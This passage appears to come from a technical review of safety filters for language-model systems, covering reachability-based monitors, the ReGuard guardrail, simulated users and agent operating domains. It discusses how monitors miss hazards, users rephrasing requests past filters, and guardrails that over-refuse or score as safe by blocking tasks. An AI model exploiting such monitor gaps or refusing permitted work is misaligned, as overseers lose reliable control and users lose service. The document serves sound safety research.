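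A shorter formula follows from splitting off the first moment. The lowest margin over the whole conversation is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the lowest margin from the next step onwards. Neither player can change the margin now, so it can stand outside their choices. What remains is the same game starting from *z*′, and its value is *V*(*z*′). Hence

*V*(*z*) = min{ *ℓ*(*z*), max over *a* of [min over *h* in *B*(*z*) of *V*(*z*′)] }

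The AI chooses its action first, and the adversary then picks the worst response. In Bajcsy and Fisac's version, the last term is the average of *V*(*z*′) over the observations the AI might receive. Hsu and colleagues instead take the worst case over all disturbances, which include sensor errors as well as outside events.

The recursion also shows that widening the bound can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it. Adding actions to *B*(*z*) gives the adversary more options, so the inner minimum either falls or stays the same.

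For small physical systems, engineers can solve the recursion by working backwards from a final step over a grid of states. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. With ten grid points per variable, six variables give a million states. A language model's encoding of a conversation typically has thousands of variables, so Bajcsy and Fisac propose approximating the solution with reinforcement learning, in which the AI's safety policy and the virtual adversary train against each other.

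### Three replies about a bowl

The microwave example is small enough to solve by hand. Let the margin be −1 once a metal bowl is in the running microwave and +1 otherwise. The chatbot can say that any bowl will do, tell the child to use a microwave-safe bowl because metal is dangerous, or refuse to help.

The calculation needs two steps, because a warning can affect the bound only after the child has read it. In the first step the chatbot replies and the child reads the reply, which takes the AI from state *z*₀ to *z*₁. In the second, the child heats the food and the chatbot adds nothing. Working backwards,

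*V*(*z*₁) = min{ +1, lowest margin that the child's allowable actions can produce }

*V*(*z*₀) = min{ +1, highest *V*(*z*₁) among the three replies }

The table gives *V*(*z*₁) for each reply under two bounds. The cautious bound lets the child do anything, including ignoring a warning they have understood. The normative bound excludes only that behaviour.

| Reply | Cautious bound | Normative bound |
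|---|---|---|
| "Any bowl" | −1 | −1 |
| "A microwave-safe bowl", with the reason | −1 | +1 |
| Refusal | −1 | −1 |
| Best available, *V*(*z*₀) | −1 | +1 |

No reply is safe under the cautious bound, because the child might use a metal bowl after any of them. The specific reply would surely prevent many accidents, but the worst case is the same for all three replies, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer it.

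Under the normative bound, only the specific reply is safe. A child who has been told that any bowl will do has no reason to avoid metal. Refusing is no safer if the child then guesses, because it does not warn the child about the danger. The value of refusing would rise to +1 if children who were refused an answer always asked an adult, but the designer would need evidence for this additional behavioural assumption.

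The +1 also depends on the child understanding the reply. If the child might not know what "microwave-safe" means, the AI's state should include that possibility, and the bound again includes the metal bowl. The chatbot could then ask the child to describe the bowl, or suggest fetching an adult, before explaining how to heat the food.

### The safety filter and Theorem 1

A safety filter works alongside the model that writes the replies, which Bajcsy and Fisac call the task policy. It has three parts:

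- The fallback policy is concerned only with avoiding failure, and the filter keeps it in reserve.
- The safety monitor takes a state and a proposed action, and checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe after that action. It gives a positive number if so and a negative one if not.
- The intervention scheme lets the action through if it passes the check, and otherwise replaces it with one that does.

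The simplest intervention scheme is a switch. With Δ for the monitor,

executed action = the proposed action if Δ(*z*, proposed action) ≥ 0, and the fallback action otherwise

Hsu and colleagues describe a robot that uses such a filter while exploring an unmapped building. The filter's fallback is to brake, so it rejects any movement that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space it has already found to be clear. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s² and can see 2 metres of clear floor, the filter keeps it below 2 m/s. The filter only makes sure that the robot can always stop in time, so the robot may never need to brake hard.

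Theorem 1 extends this to people and AI systems. If the monitor passes the fallback policy in the starting state, the AI's state never enters the failure set, whatever the task policy proposes and whatever allowable actions the human takes.

Bajcsy and Fisac adapt the result from the review by Hsu and colleagues, which is proved by induction over time. A state is recoverable if the fallback policy, used from then on, would avoid failure against all allowable behaviour. The starting state is recoverable because the monitor passed the fallback there. From any recoverable state, a proposed action passes the monitor's check only if the next state will also be recoverable. If the action fails the check, the switch applies the fallback, which works from the current state and so must still work one step later, making the next state recoverable too. Every state in the conversation is therefore recoverable,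 and no recoverable state is a failure.

This argument relies on the filter always reverting to the fallback when a proposal fails. Hsu and colleagues state a looser condition, which requires the filter to choose a passing action if the fallback itself passes but sets no requirement otherwise. A monitor that sometimes raises false alarms could reject a fallback that would work, and their condition would then allow any action. Always reverting to the fallback prevents this. Bajcsy and Fisac count a margin of exactly zero as failure, although the theorem accepts a monitor value of zero. A designer can avoid this mismatch by requiring values above zero.

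The result holds however bad the task policy is. Hsu and colleagues value this separation because it lets one team build a useful system while another builds its filter. The fallback policy's quality matters more. The theorem holds for any fallback that passes at the start, but a weak one can recover from fewer states, so the filter has to intervene more often.

The microwave example shows that refusal, an obvious choice of fallback policy for a chatbot, can be unsafe. Under the normative bound, refusal fails the monitor's check in the starting state because the child may guess, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If the task policy proposes "any bowl", the switch replaces one unsafe reply with another. With the specific reply as the fallback, the starting state passes and the theorem applies. Braking is usually a safe fallback for a robot, but a chatbot may need a different safe reply for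 each kind of danger.

When Bajcsy and Fisac wrote, engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) later tested such filters on language-model agents in simulated driving and e-commerce.

### Failures that the AI does not detect

Under Theorem 1, the AI avoids the states it recognises as possible failures. This protects people only if the AI recognises the real ones. In principle a designer can ensure this by putting a state in *F* whenever the AI cannot rule out a failure, provided the AI never rules out what is actually true. But a chatbot can seldom rule out that a child has already put a metal bowl in the microwave. Under this rule, nearly every conversation would start in *F*, and no policy could be safe. A usable chatbot therefore has to assume that some possible failures have not happened, and the theorem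 does not cover those.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured the effect of missing information with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. A filter that had only an ordinary camera let the wax overheat in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time. Both filters used the same method, but an ordinary image shows little about temperature.

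A common measure of accuracy made this weakness look minor. A simple classifier that used the ordinary images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, the figure fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who reported only the first figure could easily overestimate how well the monitor works.

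In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could detect a spill once it had happened, but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor, the model made this mistake only once. Many harms from conversation may also be detected only afterwards, such as when a user reports a bad investment after losing the money. Other harms are more like the wax, because the user never reports them.

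More sensors can help a robot. Kim and colleagues also improved safety by using the extra sensors only in training, though this made the robot more cautious. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that a second encoder can recover information the first one discarded, but not information the observations never contained. A text chatbot has fewer options than a robot. If the child does not mention what the bowl is made of, no analysis of the conversation can determine it, so the chatbot has to ask.

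### Errors in the world model

The monitor has to use the world model to predict what will happen several steps ahead. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how a learned world model can "hallucinate" in situations its training data did not cover. The filter's estimates are then too optimistic, and it may fail to prevent even kinds of failure it has learned about. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that engineers train the value function by reinforcement learning on the world model. An error in the model can therefore affect both the monitor and the fallback policy, and neither will necessarily reveal the other's mistake.

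A chatbot's world model has to predict how people respond to what they read. It might predict that a child told to use a microwave-safe bowl will look for a label, when the child actually picks the shiniest bowl in the cupboard, which is metal. Even if the bound includes using the metal bowl, the monitor could miss the danger if the model wrongly predicts what happens next.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines the ODD as all the assumptions under which the monitor is valid, including the model of how the system behaves, the disturbances it may face, and the specific equipment and software it uses for perception. On this definition, a chatbot whose world model is wrong about its user is outside its ODD even if the user does nothing unusual. The definition is logically tidy, but it makes it very hard to detect when a system has left its ODD, because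 the system would need to identify errors in its own predictions.

### Averages and worst cases

Bajcsy and Fisac's recursion averages over what the AI might observe next, while Theorem 1 promises safety at every time step. The two do not fit together without a further condition. Suppose that after a certain reply, the AI's next observation leads to a safe state with a value of +1 in nine cases out of ten, and to a failure with a value of −1 in the tenth. The average is

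0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

A monitor based on this average would pass the reply, although one conversation in ten ends in failure.

The verdict also depends on how the designer scales the margin. If failure counted as −19 instead of −1, the average would be −1 and the monitor would reject the same reply, even though both margins describe the same set of failures. In general, a monitor that compares safety at +1 with failure at −*m* allows any chance of failure up to 1/(1 + *m*). This limit is 50% for *m* = 1 and 1% for *m* = 99, and it stays above zero for any finite *m*.

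A designer can restore the link with the theorem by taking the worst case over observations, as Hsu and colleagues do. Rescaling the negative margins then doesn't change which replies pass, but the system becomes more cautious because one conceivable bad outcome is enough to rule out a reply. Alternatively, the designer can keep the average and claim only that failure is unlikely, but should then state how unlikely.

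### A true claim about the wrong people

A designer can make the theorem's conclusion easier to reach by narrowing the bound. Suppose the designer assumes every child already knows not to microwave metal. All three replies, including "any bowl", then have a value of +1. The proof would still be valid, but the designer would have removed the accident from the analysis without improving the chatbot.

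Bajcsy and Fisac first require safety for "any conceivable human behavior", but later explain that designers' rules determine which behaviour the system must treat as conceivable. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on a choice designers make before the mathematics begins, just as the safe gap between two cars depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake.

The theorem does clarify what evidence is needed about this choice. If the filter, the monitor and the world model all work as assumed, a failure can happen only when someone acts outside the bound. So

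P(failure) ≤ P(someone acts outside the bound) + P(another assumption is false)

The first term depends on how people behave, which designers can study by observing them. If one child in a hundred ignores a warning they have understood, a million such conversations could include 10,000 accidents without contradicting the theorem. The normative bound in the microwave example is reasonable only if very few children ignore the warning, or if the designer has another way to protect those who do.

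Excluding harm that people do knowingly also raises a problem specific to conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac cite a case in which a chatbot's messages fuelled a user's thoughts of self-harm. Such a user may understand the consequences of a harmful action and take it anyway. A bound that excludes this behaviour as reckless would leave some of the users who most need protection out of the safety analysis. Because the bound can depend on the AI's state, a designer could keep the exclusion for kitchen accidents and drop it when the conversation suggests that the user is in distress. The AI would then have to recognise distress reliably while it still had a safe reply.

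### Statistical assurance and the case for optimism

Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that learned systems will probably support only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future. Engineers in some other fields can aim for a certificate that rules out catastrophic failure as long as the stated assumptions hold, but generative AI is approximate, which makes it very hard to bound its uncertainty precisely. Even a high-confidence assurance would still allow extremely rare events with dramatic consequences.

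Mootz and colleagues give an example of a statistical assurance for a filter that gives every proposed action a danger score and refuses those at or above a threshold. Engineers set the threshold from held-back records, as the German Aerospace Center's researchers did for flight domains, but these records are hazards, meaning actions that led to a state from which the backup policy could not recover. The method therefore limits the chance that a new hazard gets through, which is a more dangerous error than refusing a safe action. Engineers can set this limit at 5%, for example, while a limit of one in a thousand requires at least 999 recorded hazards.

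The 5% is an average over possible sets of recorded hazards as well as over new hazards, so a particular filter may do worse. The limit also holds only if new hazards resemble the recorded ones. Users may break this condition by rephrasing a request until it gets through, whereas a robot's obstacles do not usually change in response to the filter. The limit applies to one step at a time. If a conversation included 50 hazardous proposals, each with an independent 1% chance of acceptance, the filter would accept at least one about 40% of the time.

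A filter can also meet such a limit by refusing a great deal, including safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measure part of this over-refusal by grouping similar states and actions into cells. To block every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse every safe action in any cell that contains a hazard. Suppose developers have records of 1,000 harmless exchanges, and 300 fall into cells that also contain a dangerous one. The filter would have to refuse at least 30% of harmless exchanges. A finer classifier might separate some of these from the dangerous ones, but not where the two look identical to the AI.

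Bajcsy and Fisac are nonetheless cautiously optimistic. Their filter guards against every human behaviour in the set, so it does not need to estimate how likely each one is. They argue that this makes its predictions harder to exploit for manipulating users than a detailed forecast of what each user will do. A large set also covers the behaviour of unusual people, which a model trained on typical data might miss. This second advantage depends on keeping the set large, because a designer who narrows it to make the chatbot more helpful is likely to exclude unusual behaviour first.

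Bajcsy and Fisac also expect the assurances to become stronger as AI models improve. A more capable model should predict more accurately how a conversation will develop and recognise more kinds of harm, which would address some errors in the monitor and the world model. It would still lack facts that users keep to themselves, and greater capability would not settle which users a designer may leave out. Bajcsy and Fisac think a filter could also help detect and limit misaligned behaviour by the AI itself, provided that unauthorised people cannot remove or alter the filter. They expect this to require standards and regulatory oversight.

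## Guardrails built on this model and how they performed

Pandya and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), a safety filter for language-model agents. Most language-model guardrails classify text as safe or unsafe and block unsafe text without supplying a replacement. ReGuard did well in a simulated driving task, but its tests included no real people and did not specify a set of human actions it had to withstand.

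### Training on outcomes

ReGuard is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. It scores each possible action based on a text description of the situation. The monitor rejects actions with negative scores, and the fallback policy picks the highest-scoring action.

Pandya and colleagues trained the scores by reinforcement learning in simulators. After each trial action, the simulator returned the safety margin *ℓ*, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the training moved the score *Q* towards

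*Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − *γ*) × *ℓ*(*s*′) + *γ* × min{ *ℓ*(*s*′), max over *a*′ of *Q*(*z*′, *a*′) }

Here *s*′ is the simulator's next state, *z*′ is the AI's next internal state, *a*′ is its next action and *γ* is 0.99. Suppose steering straight leaves the car 5 metres clear of an obstacle, but the best action available afterwards scores −1. The new score is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.94, so ReGuard rejects steering straight although nothing has gone wrong yet. *γ* is there to make repeated updates settle on a single answer. For the driving tasks, the formula also includes a term for reaching the end of the track.

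Training took 66 to 150 hours per task on one graphics processor. It also required a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that none is available for many agent tasks.

### Driving from a text description

In the driving task, a car moves at a constant 10 metres per second along a track with two obstacles. Every half second, the model receives a text description of distances and angles and chooses left, straight or right. The car cannot brake, so refusing to act is not a safe fallback.

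In the first experiment each model drove by itself, so the success and failure figures measure fallback policies. The last two columns measure monitors. "Privileged" is a small network that received the car's true position instead of a description.

| Model | Reached the goal | Failed | Recoverable actions accepted | Unrecoverable actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
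| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% | 52% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the privileged driver and far better than much larger models. But it had trained for 400,000 iterations on a track whose two obstacles never moved, while the larger models had only a prompt. A fairer comparison is with versions of the same small model that Pandya and colleagues trained on judgements of single actions. When a language model judged whether each action looked safe, the trained driver reached the goal in 44.4% of runs. When the judge knew the privileged driver's choice, the trained driver reached the goal in 81.9% of runs, more often than ReGuard. The accuracy of the training signal therefore made a large difference, and ReGuard got a good signal from the simulator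 without anyone having to label the right action.

ReGuard's main weakness is that its monitor passed 44% of the actions that would leave its own fallback policy unable to avoid failure (a true-negative rate of 0.56). Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates how well the fallback can recover. ReGuard's scores closely match the privileged driver's on which situations are survivable, but ReGuard drives less well, so it can crash where the privileged driver would not. Theorem 1 assumes a monitor that never passes such an action. If an agent proposed three of them during a drive and the monitor's errors were independent, the monitor would stop all three only about 18% of the time.

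Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to filter the outputs of three Llama models of increasing size. Without retraining, it raised each model's success rate more than the alternatives did. One alternative was a version of LlamaGuard, a classifier they trained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger. Its cars reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. Pairing it with the fallback policy that had reached 81.9% barely helped, because its warnings came too late for the car to escape.

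### Keeping a shopping cart under budget

In the shopping task, an agent has to bring the total for a cart of up to ten items under $50 before checkout, and can remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without training for the task, and the model ReGuard was trained from succeeded with five.

Eight carts are too few to establish an improvement. ReGuard and the untrained model failed four times in total across 16 runs, and if those failures had been distributed at random, ReGuard would have had at most one of them about 28% of the time. Removing the five most expensive items also always gives the lowest total, so a shop could enforce the budget with a few lines of ordinary code. It would need a guardrail like this only for harms that are harder to calculate.

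### Advising a simulated driver

The third task is the closest to a conversation. ReGuard gives steering advice in a sentence, and a simulated driver decides what to do. The driver is a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with one of two personas. One has no special instructions, and the other, the "urgent" driver, follows advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise picks a different direction.

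ReGuard's prompt contained the correct action, which the privileged driver had calculated, and described the urgent driver's habit. Because ReGuard did not have to work out where to steer, the experiment mainly tested its ability to persuade.

| Advice | No persona: reached goal / failed | Urgent: reached goal / failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% / 54.7% | 26.4% / 67.8% |
| ReGuard, only when its monitor intervenes | 64.2% / 25.4% | 41.6% / 57.1% |
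| Untrained model, at every step | 82.4% / 16.6% | 42.9% / 56.7% |
| ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% / 15.1% | 53.3% / 46.5% |

With the ordinary driver, even the untrained model came close to the privileged driver's 85.2%, so training could add little. Training helped more with the urgent driver, but nearly half of that driver's runs still failed, even though ReGuard had access to the right answer and to the kind of advice the driver would accept. Advice was less effective when it depended on the monitor, which intervened in 62% of steps for one driver and 72% for the other. This would be expected if the monitor missed dangerous choices, as it did in the first driving task.

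ReGuard learned to stress the danger and to put the recommended direction in capital letters. The simulated driver has fixed instructions to obey urgent advice, no matter how often it comes. A real driver who heard urgent warnings on most steps would probably start to discount them.

### The missing human adversary

Bajcsy and Fisac's recursion takes a maximum over the AI's actions and a minimum over the human's, but ReGuard's formula has only the maximum. The first two tasks have no user, and in the third the driver is part of the environment, much like the steering. The predictive action bound in effect contained one way of behaving for each persona, and the experiments did not test whether ReGuard could handle a range of behaviour. Pandya and colleagues also use a single estimate of the true state instead of every state consistent with the AI's information. They note that the more robust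 version would need a worst-case calculation.

To add a human adversary, designers would need to change the formula and also choose a narrower behavioural assumption, for example that a driver never ignores two urgent warnings in a row. If the bound allowed the driver to ignore all advice, no advice would be safe, just as no reply about the bowl was safe under the cautious bound.

Such an assumption would change when the guardrail has to act. Suppose a car with the simulation's turning radius of 12 metres is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres. It must start turning at least 8.4 metres from the obstacle's edge. The car travels 5 metres between warnings, so the first warning must come at least 13.4 metres from the edge if the driver might ignore one, and 18.4 metres if the driver might ignore two. Designers could then collect evidence on how many warnings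 real drivers ignore.

Pandya and colleagues do not derive a formal guarantee for ReGuard, though they point out that researchers have derived statistical guarantees for other learned controllers after training.

### Predicting a model's own words

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) applied the same control theory to the text a model is about to write. Reachability analysis identifies which present states lead to failure later. In their method, BRT-Align, the state is the list of numbers the model computes for its latest token (a word or part of a word). A small network uses these numbers to predict whether the finished text will be offensive. If it predicts that it will be, BRT-Align tries small random changes to the numbers and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome.

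Karnik and Bansal tested BRT-Align on five open models. With Llama2-7b, the version of the guardrail trained by reinforcement learning flagged 98.5% of the completions that turned out offensive, and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest. About 14% of Llama2-7b's completions were offensive on one standard set of test prompts. At those rates, 1,000 prompts would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. The alarm typically came seven to ten tokens before the offensive text, early enough to change it. Steering made between 54% and 85% of otherwise offensive completions inoffensive, depending on the model.

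The same classifier, trained on tweets, defined failure during training and scored the results. The success rates could therefore include text that passes the classifier without being a good answer. One steered completion included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". For all five models, the steered text was also less similar to the prompt than text from two rival methods.

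BRT-Align's analysis stops at the end of the reply and includes no model of the user, so it would not detect the danger in "any bowl will do".

### Successors in 2026

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, came closer to testing a bound on users. They model people who may grow dependent on a chatbot, using five stages that run from practical use to the displacement of human relationships. Only the last stage counts as harm. At each turn the chatbot chooses one of five kinds of reply, ranging from encouraging companionship to directing the user towards other people. It may use a reply only if at least one plan starting with that reply keeps the chance of harm over the next eight turns below a limit, such as 5%. The plan must meet this limit under each of three candidate models of the user.

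Planning helped most when protective replies had little effect. With a 5% limit and two-turn plans, 2.7% of simulated 30-turn conversations ended in harm, compared with 17.8% for a filter that remembered the conversation but did not plan. When protective replies worked well, the rates were 2.7% with planning and 3.3% with that filter, while a filter that used only the latest message also had a rate of 2.7%. Planning therefore seems worthwhile mainly for harms that are hard to reverse.

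The three candidate models differ from the user's expected profile by at most 25%. Someone who became dependent twice as fast as expected would be outside the set, so the limit would not apply to them. All the users were simulated. Picano and Niyato used 177 real messages only to check how well software detects signs of attachment, and language models supplied the reference labels.

Other work supplies parts that ReGuard lacks. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes training a controller against an opponent that learns to cause failure. A record of past opponents keeps the controller from adapting to just one. This opponent disturbs a controlled system, so a version for conversation would need an opponent that produces plausible human behaviour instead.

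*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes a filter, built from logs, to supply the missing guarantee. The filter keeps the probability of an unsafe outcome in a bounded task below a chosen ceiling, with a chosen level of statistical confidence. The certificate covers any agent whose actions pass through the filter. But logs record only how people and software have responded so far, so a change in users' behaviour could undermine the certificate.

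Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined a simpler design in which a language model predicts the consequences of each action and a gate blocks actions it classifies as risky. In digital office tasks, the gate raised safety scores for all four agents, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, it raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for one agent and lowered it for three. The design used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks. Predictions further ahead also tended to miss more risks.

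Some of the safety gain did not come from accurate predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to one agent with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by a further 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 but task completion fell to 13.7. A guardrail can evidently score well on safety by stopping the agent from completing its tasks. ReGuard's driving results are less open to this objection, because a car had to reach the goal to count as a success.

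### How closely simulated users match people

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate plausible human responses, and ReGuard's adviser test used one. Two studies in 2026 compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer, using 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. They tended to give complete information at once, while people left things out and complained more. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15% for people.

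On an index of similarity to people from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. When another model was told how people behave, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a smaller set of tasks.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 retail tasks with an AI agent, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They had set the levels by the agent's success rate with a simulated customer, so its average in simulation was 50% by design. Its average with American participants was 45.2%. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed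 in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate in simulation was 60%.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A predictive action bound generated by a language model may therefore leave out the unusual users whom a large set is supposed to protect.

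Some evidence favours the simulators. In *ToolTurns* (2026), simulated users averaged 0.851 for quality, against 0.772 for reference dialogues. But a language model assigned the scores, and it favoured longer conversations. On clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length, the scores were nearly equal. A simulated customer can also write fluent, relevant messages while being much more patient than most people.

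A simulator can also exclude a kind of behaviour altogether. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench is instructed to end the conversation only once the goal has been met. The customer therefore cannot decide against a purchase or give up. A designer could sample any number of responses from this simulator and never find out what happens when someone leaves halfway through.

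For a predictive action bound, the set of actions a simulator generates must include what real people do, even if the simulator does not resemble the average person. Neither comparison with people measured this. Researchers could measure it by recording real conversations and counting how often someone acts outside a proposed bound. Even if all 451 of Zhou and colleagues' participants had stayed inside the bound, researchers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.7% of similar users would go outside it, which could still be nearly 7,000 in a million.

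## Written domains for AI products and agents

Someone has to write a bound down before anyone can count how often users go outside it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several formats for writing down the bounds of AI products, and AI companies publish rules on who may use their models and for what. The research formats mostly limit the AI agent, a system built around a language model that can use software tools to take actions such as changing a file or moving money. Limits on the people who use AI appear mainly in usage policies, age rules and European law, and developers use software to enforce only some of them.

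### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI assessors should evaluate applications one at a time, as aviation authorities do with aircraft designs, because a general-purpose model has too many applications to assess all their risks together. Khlaaf wrote the paper in March 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits, and it appeared as a preprint in June 2026. The paper proposes an ODD with five categories.

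| Category | What it covers | Some of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health; law; finance |
| Users and agents | People who build, run, check or use the system, or whose data it uses | End user; data labeller; human reviewer |
| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises | Training data; source code; user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Traits that can make harm fall unequally | Race; age; disability; language |
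| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Data; computing power; staff; money |

Each category becomes a column in a hazard table. One of Khlaaf's sample rows concerns a neural network that classifies skin cancer.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design, specifically model training |
| Hazard | The training data represent some groups poorly |
| Trigger event | Somebody uses the classifier on non-white skin |
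| Application | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Potential effect | The classifier misses a cancer or labels it benign |
| Risk index | 2B |

In the risk index, 2 stands for critical severity and B for a probable event. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to later research, so the B is only an illustration. Another assessor might reasonably choose 1B, because category 1 includes death and a missed melanoma can kill.

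Assessors then choose a mitigation, recalculate the index, and repeat until they have dealt with every unacceptable risk. Khlaaf leaves the mitigation for this row blank. A developer might add more images of darker skin to the training data, or might exclude the classifier's use on skin tones for which it has not passed its tests. Only the exclusion would be an ODD limit, and it would deny the service to people the data already represented poorly.

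The five categories describe who and what a hazard involves, but they do not limit what users do. In this row, "race" identifies who is likely to be harmed, and "end user" does not specify how that person behaves. The user might photograph a mole in poor light, or cancel a doctor's appointment after a reassuring result. To make a safety claim, a developer would still need to decide which of these actions the system must withstand.

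Khlaaf asks assessors to consider every category and subcategory, including how they interact. For a single application, eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset give 1,064 combinations, before counting the vectors. Assessors could dismiss most of these quickly, and the list makes it harder to forget a group of people. For example, a developer who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss the skin cancer hazard.

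### A profile for one deployed agent

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, come closer to a list of permitted values. Their working draft of September 2026 comes largely from MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks. (The first author is Mike Hsu, a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, and not the Hsu who reviewed safety filters.) An Agent Reliability Profile claims that one deployed agent works reliably within a stated boundary. For a deployment *D*, the boundary is

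*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

One of the draft's examples is an agent that helps a bank to sort alerts about possible money laundering.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Autonomy tier, from T0 (only suggests) to T4 (acts without approval at the time) | T2: the agent works through the whole alert, but an analyst approves any decision |
| *O* | ODD, including the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction | Retail alerts about two patterns: payments split to avoid reporting limits, and money that moves on quickly |
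| *A*⁺ | Permitted actions | Read case data; query transactions; draft a report; recommend a decision |
| *A*⁻ | Prohibited actions | Close a case; file a report with a regulator; freeze an account; contact a customer |
| *C* | Control envelope, the safeguards around the agent | Analyst approval; read-only access to customer data; a record that preserves the evidence |

The claim does not cover alerts about terrorist financing or sanctions evasion. It applies only to this bank's configuration, because the same product with different access rights could do quite different things. The ODD defines only part of the boundary here, whereas a carmaker would usually put the speed limit and the weather conditions in the same document.

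Each part of the claim can be tested. The autonomy claim fails if the approval logs show that analysts accept proposals without considering them. The domain claim fails if the agent keeps operating after leaving its domain. The action claim fails if the agent's access rights include a prohibited class of action, and the control claim fails if a documented safeguard is missing from the running system.

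The claim can also end without being proved wrong. A Profile expires after a stated period, one month in this example, and normally becomes void sooner if the bank extends the agent to a new domain, gives it more consequential powers, removes a critical safeguard, or installs a new model that might behave differently. Some smaller changes require only partial retesting.

As with the York method, a bank could not excuse an incident by arguing that the agent had already left its domain, because the bank also claims that the agent will recognise when it has left and then stop, refuse or ask for help.

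The Profile also gives the source of each entry, which can be a measurement, the running configuration, a signed document or a statement from a named owner. An entry with no source counts as absent. Assurance has three levels. At Level 1 the bank compiles its own documents and settings, at Level 2 the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. The headline level is the lowest level across the four axes of autonomy, domain, actions and controls, so an agent with independently tested controls but an untested autonomy tier has a headline level of 1.

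### Testing the person who approves

Most of the Profile limits the agent, but the T2 tier also assumes that the analyst considers each proposal before approving it. Hsu and colleagues do not accept a click on the approval button as proof of this. If analysts approve almost everything immediately, the deployment counts as T3, in which the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain. Tesla's and Ford's engagement checks had a similar weakness, because drivers could pass them without watching the road.

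The draft suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often analysts edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the analysts catch. By the calculation used for Waymo's closed lanes, the bank would need 59 catches without a miss to be 95% confident that analysts miss fewer than 5% of such errors. Pooling the results could hide a careless analyst among careful ones, so the bank might need to test people separately. Analysts who know about the tests may also pay more attention than usual. The draft lists as an open question whether the results predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

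The scheme is still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues' first criterion for success is that two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

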